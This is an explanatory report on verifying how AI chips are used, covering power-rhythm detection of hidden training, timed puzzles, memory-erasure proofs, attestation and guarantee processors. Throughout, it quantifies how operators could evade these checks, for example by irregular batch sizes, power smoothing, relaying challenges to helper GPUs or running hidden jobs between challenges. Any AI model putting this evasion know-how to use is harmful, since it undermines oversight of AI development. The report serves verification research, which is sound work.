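In a large training run, each GPU works on its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The GPUs then exchange results so that they all start the next step with the same weights, and none can continue until the slowest has finished. They draw close to full power while calculating and much less while exchanging results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from production in which power dropped at intervals ranging from one second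 to tens of seconds. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts during calculation and 7 megawatts during the exchange.

The swings are large because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts in step, the building's power varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically varies by only about √10,000 × 300 watts, or 30 kilowatts.

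When GPUs run inference for many users, their power draws are closer to independent. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that GPUs serving language models move rapidly between prefill, decode and idling. Requests arrive at different times, and the serving software adds and removes conversations at every step, so the GPUs do not switch between these states in unison.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

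Training makes a data centre's power draw fluctuate, and the frequency changes as training speeds up and slows down. One overheating chip or congested network link can delay the whole run for seconds to hours. A steady run would be easy to detect, because the power would fluctuate strongly at one frequency. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a detector that tracks the frequency as it changes, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

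The detector divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping windows of 16 seconds. For each window, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz). It then calculates each frequency's contrast:

L = ln(S/Sₘ)

S is the strength of the fluctuation at that frequency and Sₘ is the median strength across all 23. A frequency with the median strength has a contrast of 0, and one about 2.7 times as strong has a contrast of 1.

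Noise also produces a strongest frequency in every window, but it tends to jump around, whereas a training rhythm drifts slowly. The detector therefore looks for a path that has high contrast and few jumps. Its test statistic is the score of the best path:

V = (1/N) × max[ΣLⱼ(kⱼ) − λΣ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

N is the number of windows, kⱼ is the index of the frequency chosen in window j, and Lⱼ(kⱼ) is that frequency's contrast. λ is the penalty for each step to a neighbouring frequency and is set to 1.

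The example below has three windows and three frequencies. Each cell gives the contrast, followed in brackets by the best total score of any path that ends in that cell.

| Frequency | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 Hz | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.3) | 1.9 (4.3) |
| 0.88 Hz | 0.5 (0.5) | 2.4 (3.4) | 0.4 (3.8) |
| 0.81 Hz | 2.0 (2.0) | 0.3 (2.3) | 0.6 (3.0) |

A path can reach 0.88 Hz in window 2 by staying there, which carries over 0.5 points, or by moving up from 0.81 Hz, which carries over 2.0 points minus a penalty of 1. Moving up is better, and adding the contrast of 2.4 brings the total to 3.4. The highest total in window 3 is 4.3, and tracing that path backwards gives a rhythm that rose from 0.81 to 0.94 Hz. V is 4.3/3, or about 1.43. A path that stayed at 0.88 Hz throughout would score only 1.1.

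This procedure is the Viterbi algorithm. It keeps only the best path to each frequency, so it needs a few hundred comparisons per window instead of checking each of the 23³⁶ possible paths.

Even a recording that contains only noise has a best path. Kimpson and colleagues therefore set an alarm threshold of about 0.91, the score that 1% of simulated recordings exceeded when the main job was inference.

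### Results in simulation

All the detection results come from simulated power draw. The model of power draw during training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* by Ko and Zhu (2025), who based it on published measurements because data for the newest data centres were not public. In this model, each training step lasts about a second, and power falls by about 30% while the chips communicate. Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference model themselves and had no facility measurements to check it against.

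One large job used 90% of the AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. When the large job was training, the tracker detected it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The detection rate was lowest when the job's rhythm drifted very widely. With moderate drift, the tracker detected every run, while a test for a fixed frequency detected only 23%.

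The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages, which mix the high and low phases of a one-second training step. These requirements rule out some of the equipment already in data centres. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) explains that power supplies in Meta's racks report one-second averages, which the company logs every few seconds. Grid companies may have better instruments, which the data centre's operator would not control. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes widely used grid sensors that report 30 to 120 times a second.

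### What it costs to hide

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight types of disguise at 46 settings. Some made the rhythm irregular, while others moved it, softened it or mixed the training with other work. The tracker detected training in at least 95% of recordings at 43 of the settings. Random pauses between steps hid training in at most 24% of recordings, and at that setting training took about 2.6 times as long.

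The most effective disguise was to vary greatly the amount of work between updates. The researchers tried two forms:

| Form of disguise | Five-minute recordings missed | Runs caught over time | Extra compute to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More work per update on average | 55% | 68% in an hour, all within six hours | 267% |
| Same average work per update | 73% | 44% in an hour, 87% within a day | 93% |

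Neither form slows the chips down, but the model learns less from the same amount of data. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues' *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) gives a formula for the progress made by one update, as a share of the most that any single update could make:

h(B) = B/(B + Bₙ)

B is the amount of data used for the update, and Bₙ measures how much the data vary. In the test runs, Bₙ was about 14 small batches. An update that uses 8 small batches therefore makes 36% of the possible progress, and one that uses 64 makes 82%, so eight times the data produces little more than twice the progress.

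The test model had only 30 million parameters, so the penalty at frontier scale is uncertain. Tuning the training settings separately for honest and disguised training reduced the penalty from 93% to 81%. The formula also predicts a smaller penalty when updates use little data compared with Bₙ, as might be the case for some developers.

The detection rates over a day come from combining up to 288 five-minute recordings. To keep false alarms from accumulating, Kimpson and colleagues convert each score into a multiplier:

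e = 1/(2√p)

Here p is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated recordings without the large training run that scored at least as high. An average recording has a p of 0.5 and a multiplier of about 0.7, while one in the top 1% has a multiplier of 5. The alarm goes off when the product of all the multipliers exceeds 1,000. A recording that outscores all 5,000 has a multiplier of about 35, so two such recordings set off the alarm in ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

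Watching for longer would not catch every disguised run. With the second form of the disguise, 26 of 200 runs (13%) went undetected for the whole day. For 25 of them the product did not tend to grow, so the test would probably never flag them. Whether a run was detected depended largely on its rhythm, which the simulation chose at random. An operator who knew the detector could choose a favourable rhythm and would probably avoid detection more than 13% of the time.

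### Other loads with a rhythm

An alarm shows that the power draw has a persistent rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including a repetitive non-AI program, a cycling power controller and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. They gave three classifiers more information than the tracker's score, and each still labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. Servers that run only prefill, or that process large batches of text offline, might also cause false alarms.

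Measurements from a real site show how hard it can be to interpret a rhythm in power use. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, investigated swings of 10–15 megawatts near a 100-megawatt data centre in Dominion Energy's network. A year of data showed that the swings came from the data centre's normal operation, although they had looked like a grid fault because they seemed to follow the failure of a power line. They most often repeated at 0.2 Hz, but the frequency was 0.7 Hz in the first summer and 0.4 Hz about a year later. The study does not identify the workload that caused the swings, and a verifier who detected them in the same data would still have to ask what it was.

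Electrical equipment can itself make power oscillate. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas whose power oscillated at about 23 Hz. A grid sensor reporting 30 times a second was too slow to capture this and showed it as 7.5 Hz. At two readings a second, with no filter to remove fast fluctuations, the slowest meter that worked in Kimpson's simulation could similarly show a 23 Hz oscillation as one of about 1 Hz, where the detector looks for training. A filter would prevent this, but the meter would then need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the detector's whole range.

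Kimpson and colleagues suggest listing the known rhythms of each facility so that the verifier can discount them. The list would reduce false alarms, but an operator who knew it could adjust the training to match one of the listed rhythms.

### Power smoothing

The simulation did not include batteries or other equipment that could flatten the power draw completely. This is a serious gap because honest operators have reasons to smooth their power draw. Repeated swings can damage generators, and grid companies have begun to propose limits. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the Texas grid operator would prohibit repeated changes of more than 10 megawatts within five seconds.

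Smoothing also reduces performance much less than the disguises in the simulation did. Ardestani and colleagues describe software at Meta's 150-megawatt data centre, which has about 83,000 GPUs. The software gives the GPUs pointless calculations whenever their power would otherwise drop. In a training run across the site, it removed all visible pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%.

Energy storage can do the same without wasting calculations. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with 65 joules of storage for each GPU. To flatten a regular swing, the storage must hold

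E = ΔP × r × (1 − r) × T

where ΔP is the size of the swing, r is the share of each step spent at high power, and T is the length of the step. For a swing of 800 watts, a one-second step and 70% of the time at high power, E is 168 joules. The built-in storage alone would therefore leave part of that rhythm in place. Larger batteries could remove more of it, and Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that spreads a sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds.

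Smoothing that satisfies a grid company might still leave a detectable rhythm. An 8-megawatt swing would meet the Texas limit and still be obvious on a good meter. In the simulation, the tracker also detected every run whose operator had raised the power during the quiet phases. Nobody has tested the tracker on smoothed power from a real data centre.

If the operator uses a battery, the verifier can put a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the rack, the meter has to go there too. Moving the meter doesn't help against software like Meta's, because the GPU's own power draw is already steady. A fast probe on a single GPU might still distinguish the software's pointless calculations from training, but neither probe study tested this.

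### Slow, asynchronous and scattered training

Power draw in the largest training runs may fluctuate too slowly for the detector's frequency range. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a training step for Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds, which corresponds to 0.16 Hz, about half the lowest frequency in the search. Jensen and colleagues tested their battery on a power trace with an even slower rhythm, whose largest dips came 22 seconds apart. The tracker might still detect such runs, because sharp swings also produce weaker fluctuations at multiples of their main frequency. The verifier could also search lower frequencies by using longer windows, but the tracker would then follow changes in the rhythm more slowly.

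The detector also assumes that the chips work in step. Asynchronous training lets groups of chips continue without waiting for each other, so the swings in their power draw may cancel out. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes DiLoCo, an intermediate method in which each group takes many training steps between exchanges with the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a later version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. If each site holds one large group, its chips still work in step and its power draw should still have a rhythm. If each site holds many small groups, there might be no common rhythm to detect.

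Splitting a training run across sites also makes it a smaller part of each site's power use. In simulation, the tracker detected every run even when the main training job used only 20% of the AI power, but other training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. This is weak evidence that it would detect a small training job running alongside a large chatbot service. In a separate test, training used half the power and unrelated work used the other half, and all three classifiers detected every run. Detection has not been tested when training uses a smaller share and inference uses the rest.

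## Testing a chip with timed puzzles and full memory

Besides metering the effects of whatever work the operator chooses to run, a verifier can give the chip a task and time the answer. Every chip has a top speed and a fixed amount of memory, so a task that needs nearly all of either leaves little room for other work. If an idle chip needs ten seconds for the task and a hidden job takes up half of the chip, the answer will arrive after about twenty seconds.

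The operator's software can forge a utilisation reading, but it can't return the right answer to a hard calculation faster than the hardware can compute it. Monfared and colleagues designed four tests on this principle for verifiers who trust neither the host nor the GPU's firmware. They present the results as statistical evidence, not proof, of how busy a chip is.

### Puzzles that keep the chip busy

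Three of the tests occupy the chip's arithmetic units. In each round, the verifier builds a puzzle from a fresh random number, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. The verifier checks the answer and subtracts an allowance for network delay from the response time, then averages the times over many rounds. The chip fails if the average exceeds 1/λ seconds, where λ is the number of rounds per second it should complete.

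The first test resembles cryptocurrency mining. A hash function turns any input into a number, called a hash, that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The verifier sends a random number and a target, and the chip has to find an input that, combined with the random number, gives a hash below the target. If one input in a million qualifies, the chip needs a million attempts on average, while the verifier can check the answer with one. Each attempt uses about a megabyte of memory, which reduces the incentive to pass the puzzle to a specialised mining chip.

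Monfared and colleagues ran this test on an NVIDIA T4, an older data-centre GPU. Answers took longer when the chip was also running TinyLlama, a language model that used about 2 GB of its memory, and longer still with Qwen2.5-7B, which used about 9 GB. A late answer therefore suggests that other work is competing for the chip, but it may also be bad luck, because the chip finds the answer by trial and error. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of n times has a typical relative error of 1/√n. After 100 puzzles the error is still 10%, enough to hide a job that slows the chip by 5%. Reducing it to 1% takes 10,000 puzzles.

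The second test is matrix multiplication, which accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. The random number determines two large matrices, A and B, and the chip has to multiply them. To check the answer, C, without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If r consists of zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes this comparison at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues make five comparisons, and a wrong answer would pass all five at most about 3% of the time.

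The tests used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns on an H100. One multiplication of that size takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, while the five comparisons take about 3 × 10¹⁰, or roughly 2,000 times fewer. This puzzle also involves trial and error, so its response times vary with luck. Larger language models running on the same chip delayed the answers more. A late answer to this puzzle points to competition for the matrix units.

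The third test uses a *verifiable delay function*, a calculation whose steps have to run in order. The chip starts with a number x, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by N, and repeats this T times:

y = x^(2^T) mod N

With x = 3, N = 35 and T = 3, the successive results are 9, 11 and 16. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up the chain. The chip returns y with a proof that is much faster to check than the chain was to compute.

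A single chain of squarings would leave most of a GPU idle, so Monfared and colleagues ran 256 chains at once on the T4, each about a million steps long. Response times varied much less than in the hash test, so the verifier needs fewer rounds. However, squaring uses the GPU's general arithmetic units rather than its matrix units. The delay caused by a language model depended on which units the model used, so a hidden job that relies mainly on the matrix units might cause little delay.

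As with a profiler's spot checks, the operator can evade occasional puzzles by pausing the hidden job while the chip answers, so the verifier has to send puzzles continuously. In ten-minute trials alongside language models, the continuous tests raised power draw and took up memory, and the hash and delay puzzles noticeably slowed the models.

A research note, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, describes an extreme version in which the puzzles come so close together that the chip has no time for anything else. This would show that the chip is doing no other work, but according to the note, inspectors could establish that more simply by checking that the chip is switched off. The note also outlines a version in which the chip can run one permitted program, but this relies on cryptographic methods that would add an enormous amount of computation.

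### Random data in the chip's memory

Memory takes longer to clear than arithmetic units do, and the fourth test relies on this difference. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's main memory with random data. Later, at an unpredictable moment, it sends a new random number. The chip has to calculate a hash that combines this number with data from scattered places in the memory. The verifier checks the hash and how long the chip took to return it.

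Suppose the data take up 40 GB. An H100 can read its own memory at about 3.35 TB a second, so reading all the data takes

40 / 3,350 ≈ 0.012 seconds

If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a hidden job, they have to come back over a link that carries about 64 GB a second:

40 / 64 ≈ 0.6 seconds

The answer is then about 0.6 seconds late, which even a verifier on a remote network could notice. If the operator moved only 4 GB, the delay would be just 0.06 seconds, so the smallest diversion of memory that the verifier can detect depends on how much response times normally vary.

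The data must be incompressible, meaning that no shorter description of them exists. An operator could replace 40 GB of zeros with a one-line instruction to write zeros, but storing 40 GB of truly random data takes 40 GB. The random number in the challenge must also be unpredictable. If the operator knew it in advance, the chip could calculate the answer early, keep those few bytes, and discard the data.

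Monfared and colleagues ran 550 tests on an H100 holding 60 GB of random data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when they came from the host's memory than when they came from the chip's own, and the difference was still detectable over a remote connection. They also ran language models alongside the data. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit in the remaining memory and forced some of the data into the host's memory, which noticeably delayed the answer.

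The test limits the size of a hidden job but doesn't rule one out. An 80 GB chip holding 60 GB of random data has 20 GB left, which is enough to run a model with 9 billion two-byte weights. The test's main drawback is that legitimate work must also fit in that 20 GB. The test used almost no extra power and barely slowed the models that did fit.

The operator might also run the hidden job between challenges. In Monfared and colleagues' design, the verifier waits a random time of up to 120 seconds before each new challenge, with every length equally likely. An operator who knows this would move the data out immediately after a challenge, run the hidden job for ten seconds, and put the data back. The chance of a challenge during those ten seconds is 10/120, or about 8%. Over 20 challenges, which take about 20 minutes, the verifier would catch this operator about 82% of the time, and the hidden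 job would run for only a sixth of the period.

Exponentially distributed waiting times would have an advantage against this strategy, although Monfared and colleagues found no practical advantage in changing the schedule. With the same average wait of 60 seconds, a challenge would be equally likely at every moment, including just after the last one, and would have about a 15% chance of interrupting each ten-second job.

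### Proving that memory has been erased

If the verifier fills all of a machine's memory, nothing stored there before can remain. If the verifier wipes every machine in a cluster once a day, and network restrictions stop the operator from saving a model's weights elsewhere, no hidden training run can build on more than a day's work.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design on a server with H200 GPUs. Sending enough random data to fill the 500 TB of storage in a large rack would take two to three hours over a typical link. The company therefore used a method from Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, in which the verifier sends only a short seed and the machine generates the data itself.

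Anyone with the seed can regenerate the data, so the method has to make regeneration slow. The machine fills each memory location n with a label:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

H is a hash function, and p₁ to pₖ are earlier locations whose labels the machine needs first. Recomputing a missing label therefore means recomputing others that lead to it. Bursuc and colleagues designed the pattern of connections so that this is slow for every label the machine has to keep. The verifier asks for labels from random locations and sets a deadline that allows time to look up a label but not to recompute it.

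Amodo Design assumed that a message to the machine and back takes at most a millisecond. The server's processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in that time. Calculating a missing label would take at least 65,536 hashes, or about 1.6 milliseconds, so the answer would miss the deadline. But an operator who could calculate hashes twice as fast would need only 0.8 milliseconds and would pass. The verifier therefore has to know the fastest hardware the operator could use.

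Making labels hard to recompute also makes them slow to produce. With a single pattern of connections for 130 GiB of memory, the machine must produce about 2,000 times as many labels as it keeps, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller patterns is much faster. From the H200 results, samdorey estimates 43 minutes for one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system without its disks, and about 24 hours with them. The test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB a second, but averaged only about 160 over a full terabyte.

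The wipe has to cover all the memory at once, or the operator could move hidden data to disks that haven't been wiped yet. It can't overwrite the software that runs it, though, so some memory stays unwiped. samdorey expects to get this remainder below 1 GiB. That is very little for one tray, but 1,000 trays with 1 GiB each would have about a terabyte in total. This could hold 500 billion two-byte weights, although the software would take up some of the space.

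### Checking that the right code is running

Timing can also show which program a chip is running. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) adapts an older method for ordinary processors to the A100. Unlike key-based attestation, it needs no secret inside the chip. The verifier sends the GPU a program that calculates a checksum of its own instructions, reading them in an order that depends on a random number. The program occupies all of the chip's multiprocessors and registers. If an attacker changes the program, either the checksum is wrong or the extra instructions needed to fake the right one delay the answer. If the answer is correct and on time, the program checks the job the verifier wants to run and then starts it.

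The method can detect a single added instruction. In the basic version, the GPU runs a loop of 428 instructions 100,000 times, which takes 0.4941 seconds on average. The verifier rejects any run that takes longer than 0.4964 seconds, a limit that should produce about one false alarm in 200 checks. Adding one instruction that does nothing raised the average to 0.4977 seconds and the fastest time to 0.4966 seconds, which is still over the limit.

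With this version, however, an attacker could run altered code while calculating the checksum from an intact copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues made the program rewrite some of its instructions as it runs. But the GPU loaded the new instructions too slowly to stay fully occupied, and an attacker could use the idle time to hide extra work.

| Version of the program | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time on the GPU | Time for the verifier to check the answer |
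|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0.49 seconds | 22–102 seconds |
| Rewrites its own instructions | 75% | 0.13 seconds | 10–47 seconds |
| Rewrites its own instructions, with extra work to fill the gaps | 100% | 12.4 seconds | 8–39 minutes |

The checking times depend on the verifier's processor. Ivanov and colleagues consider the last version too slow to be practical and think chip makers could fix the problem with an instruction that clears old code from the GPU's cache.

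SAGE also requires trust that a treaty inspector might not have. The verifier's software runs in a protected area of the host's Intel processor, and Monfared and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly broken this technology. The software needs the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and it relies on the GPU's driver, which a dishonest operator could replace. The guarantee lasts only until the approved job finishes, after which the operator can load something else.

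### Help from another machine

A correct answer on time shows that some hardware did the work, but not necessarily the chip under test. The operator could forward the challenge to an idle GPU and return its answer. In the memory test, a second GPU that holds the data could calculate the hash itself, so only a few bytes would have to cross the network.

Earlier erasure methods avoided this problem by assuming that the device couldn't communicate with anyone but the verifier. Bursuc and colleagues proved that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that any helper is too far away to reply before the deadline. This assumption suits a small device with a distant attacker better than a data centre, where helpers are in the next rack.

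Cankaya estimates in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that reading from a server's own memory takes about 70–200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1–2 microseconds. Amodo Design's one-millisecond deadline would therefore leave time for hundreds of fetches from another server. SAGE has a similar problem because it allows 2.3 milliseconds beyond the normal time, so a faster GPU nearby could return the answer within the limit. Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the test until this margin is smaller than the network delay, but inside a data centre that delay may be only a few microseconds.

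In principle, a timing device at the server's network port could tell local memory from remote memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this for two neighbouring servers. Experiments with very precise timing have used a direct connection and far smaller memories. In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) connected a small computer directly to a timing device and took about ten seconds to check 192 KB of memory. An H100 has about 400,000 times as much.

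Monfared and colleagues restrict the possible helpers in another way. Different GPU models round numbers slightly differently, so a standard calculation produces small errors characteristic of the model. Mixing these errors into the memory test should stop a different GPU model from answering, but an identical GPU still could. They accept this limitation, which may be reasonable if the aim is to keep work on an approved type of chip, but a data centre with thousands of identical GPUs has many possible helpers.

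The verifier can limit the spare hardware available for cheating by testing every declared chip at once. Each chip must then hold its own 60 GB of random data, so an operator who wants to free one chip needs another 60 GB of equally fast memory elsewhere. A GPU that is busy with its own computing puzzle also can't solve another GPU's puzzle in time. Simultaneous testing fails if the operator has undeclared GPUs connected to the cluster, so the verifier would have to find those or disconnect the cables during the test.

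### Testing an operator who controls the software

These methods are most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle. The energy calculation by Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden work equal to 26% of capacity on an A100 declared completely idle. Running puzzles continuously would leave much less capacity for hidden work, and filling nearly all of the memory with random data would leave no space for a large model. An operator who controls the driver could refuse to run the tests or slow them down, but either would count as failing the test.

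The verifier still needs an accurate figure for the chip's top speed. If the operator lowered the clock speed while the verifier recorded normal response times, the chip could later run at full speed and use the time saved for hidden work. The verifier should therefore measure the fastest possible response times on its own chips.

Timed puzzles reveal little about a chip that serves customers. A late answer shows that the chip was busy, which the operator had already declared, but not whether it was running a popular chatbot or hidden training. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure how often their tests raise false alarms or miss hidden jobs, so it is unclear how small a hidden job the tests would detect when it runs alongside permitted work.

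Cankaya describes a version that would suit working chips better. The verifier asks for pieces of the data that the operator says is already in memory, such as the declared model's weights, instead of filling the memory with random data. A slow reply suggests that the weights are somewhere else and that the memory holds something undeclared. The chip can continue its normal work, but the verifier needs a way to check the replies without learning the weights. A quick reply shows only that the declared model was in memory, not how much of the chip's time it used.

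## Attestation and monitoring processors inside the hardware

Timed tests cannot reliably distinguish a chip from an identical one nearby. A secret key in each chip solves this problem, because no other chip can sign a reply with that key. *Attestation* uses such a key to produce a signed statement of a device's identity and the software it has loaded. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported attestation since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The statement identifies the chip's firmware but not its workload, so some researchers propose adding a second processor to monitor the workload.

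### One attestation exchange

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The chip signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how this works on an H100. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the key fused into each chip, and further certificates link that certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate.

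When the chip starts, it records a hash of each important piece of firmware. Changing even one bit of the firmware would change its hash. The chip then combines its fused secret with some of these hashes to create a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports.

Suppose a regulator wants to check a GPU, and the approved hash for one piece of firmware is 7c41. (Real hashes are much longer.)

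| Step | Example | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier sends a fresh random number | 58203 | Nothing yet, but no older report can contain this number |
| The verifier checks the certificates | Five certificates, ending with NVIDIA's root | The key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU, and NVIDIA has not revoked it |
| The chip returns a signed report | 58203 and 64 measurement records | This GPU signed the report after the challenge |
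| The verifier compares the records with approved values | 7c41 received, 7c41 approved | The measured firmware and settings match |

The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a dishonest driver can't substitute a false one. It gets the approved values from signed files that NVIDIA publishes. If someone had altered the firmware, the recorded value would not match the approved one and the check would fail.

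Successful attestation establishes that a particular genuine GPU was running approved firmware with approved settings. It doesn't establish what program the GPU was running or how much computation it did. It also doesn't establish that this is the GPU in the rack the verifier meant to check, because the operator could forward the challenge to another GPU. In a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed such relay and substitution attacks among the open problems in extending attestation to whole racks.

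### From approved firmware to an approved workload

The same firmware can run a permitted chatbot or a forbidden training job, so the signed record has to include the programs running on top of the firmware to show which one is running.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way for an auditor with the full logs to confirm that a training run used the declared code and data. Keys in the host's processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. But the developer could run another job without the recording software, and the signed record wouldn't include it.

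*GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, goes further by having the accelerator check the whole sequence of tasks sent by the host before running it. To multiply two matrices, for example, the host tells the chip to copy them in, multiply them and copy the result out. A malicious host could add another copy task to steal the data. The researchers built a working version by modifying the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A. In the tests they highlight, it slowed inference by less than 1% and training by at most 0.16%, although the language model they trained had only 162 million parameters.

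The design protects a model's owner, who knows what the sequence should be. A regulator could use the same check to confirm that a chip ran a declared sequence, but would still have to work out whether that sequence was permitted.

### Confidential computing protects work and hides it

*Confidential computing* uses hardware to hide a program and its data from whoever runs the machine. On NVIDIA's GPUs, it depends on a similar feature in the host's Intel or AMD processor. The tenant's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the cloud company's software can't read it. Data travels to the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts it in memory that the host can't reach. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that a tenant can withhold the key to an encrypted model until attestation succeeds.

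*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested this barrier by trying to read an H100's control registers from outside. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78% of locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of the registers do, so the paper couldn't establish whether those values exposed any secrets. It also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the surrounding information readable. A hostile host might use this information to follow the status of commands, or to repeat, reorder or drop them.

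The protection is not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Confidential computing also doesn't fix flaws in the tenant's own program. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, data travels unencrypted over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt this traffic for up to eight GPUs. According to VentureBeat, Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack system announced in 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 host processors.

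This protection is valuable to a hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud provider it doesn't fully trust, but it also hides a dishonest tenant's work from an honest provider. NVIDIA acknowledges that a provider can't assume a tenant's workload is benign.

In full confidential mode, the GPU disables its performance counters, so the provider can't use them to count operations as *Wave* does. It also restricts remote management tools to basic information about the card's health. The hypervisor can't collect driver readings either, as with any pass-through GPU. The provider still has its bills, the volume of network traffic, and measurements from outside the chip, such as supply current. It can also stop the job, because confidential computing doesn't guarantee it will keep running.

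A monitoring program inside the protected environment might satisfy both the tenant and the provider. Petrie and Aarne suggest that software could check a workload there and sign a certificate that the workload passed, without revealing the model. The tenant could inspect the program to make sure it releases nothing else, and the provider could use attestation to confirm that the tenant hadn't replaced it. But the program would run in a virtual machine that the tenant otherwise controls, so it would also need protection from the tenant.

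### A second processor beside the accelerator

In the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) design, a *guarantee processor* sits beside the accelerator and signs statements about the accelerator's work. In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through an *interlock*, which gives the guarantee processor access to that data. The sealed enclosure stops the operator from wiring around the interlock.

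This design requires much less trust in the accelerator, which the guarantee processor can treat as a black box. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, which lets the guarantee processor control which chips work together.

An interlock close to the chip can observe more, but has to handle more data. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB a second with its main memory, 900 GB over NVLink, and 128 GB over the link that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte. For NVLink, as a share of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, that is

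(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

The same calculation gives about 11% for main memory and 0.5% for the network link. Dedicated encryption circuits would do this work, so the percentages indicate extra hardware and energy rather than a loss of speed.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to start with the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data-centre companies can already replace this card, and Amazon uses its own. But a network card doesn't handle traffic between GPUs in the same server, so the enclosure would probably have to cover the whole server. The card would also need to read the GPU's memory to check the work, which NVIDIA's confidential mode currently prevents other devices from doing. Unless NVIDIA changes this, a data centre might have to choose between confidential mode and the card's checks.

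To check the work, the developer's software would declare each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample of the results. It could be far slower than the accelerator. Repeating the work of one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip takes roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If 5% of the declared results were false, 100 random checks would find at least one with a probability of

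1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

These checks catch false declarations but not extra work that the developer never declared.

### Counting training operations across many chips

A large training run uses thousands of chips, so no single guarantee processor can count all the operations behind the finished model. A complete record would also be unwieldy. If each of 100,000 chips added 10 KB a second, the record would grow by 1 GB every second.

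Petrie and Aarne propose a much shorter log that lists each chip and the number of operations it has performed since it was last switched on. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches the log. The receiving interlock adds any chips it hasn't listed and, for those it has, keeps the higher number:

Lₙₑᵥᵥ(i) = max(Lₒₗd(i), Lᵣₑcₑᵢᵥₑd(i))

where L(i) is the count for chip i. The example below has two chips, A and B.

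| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

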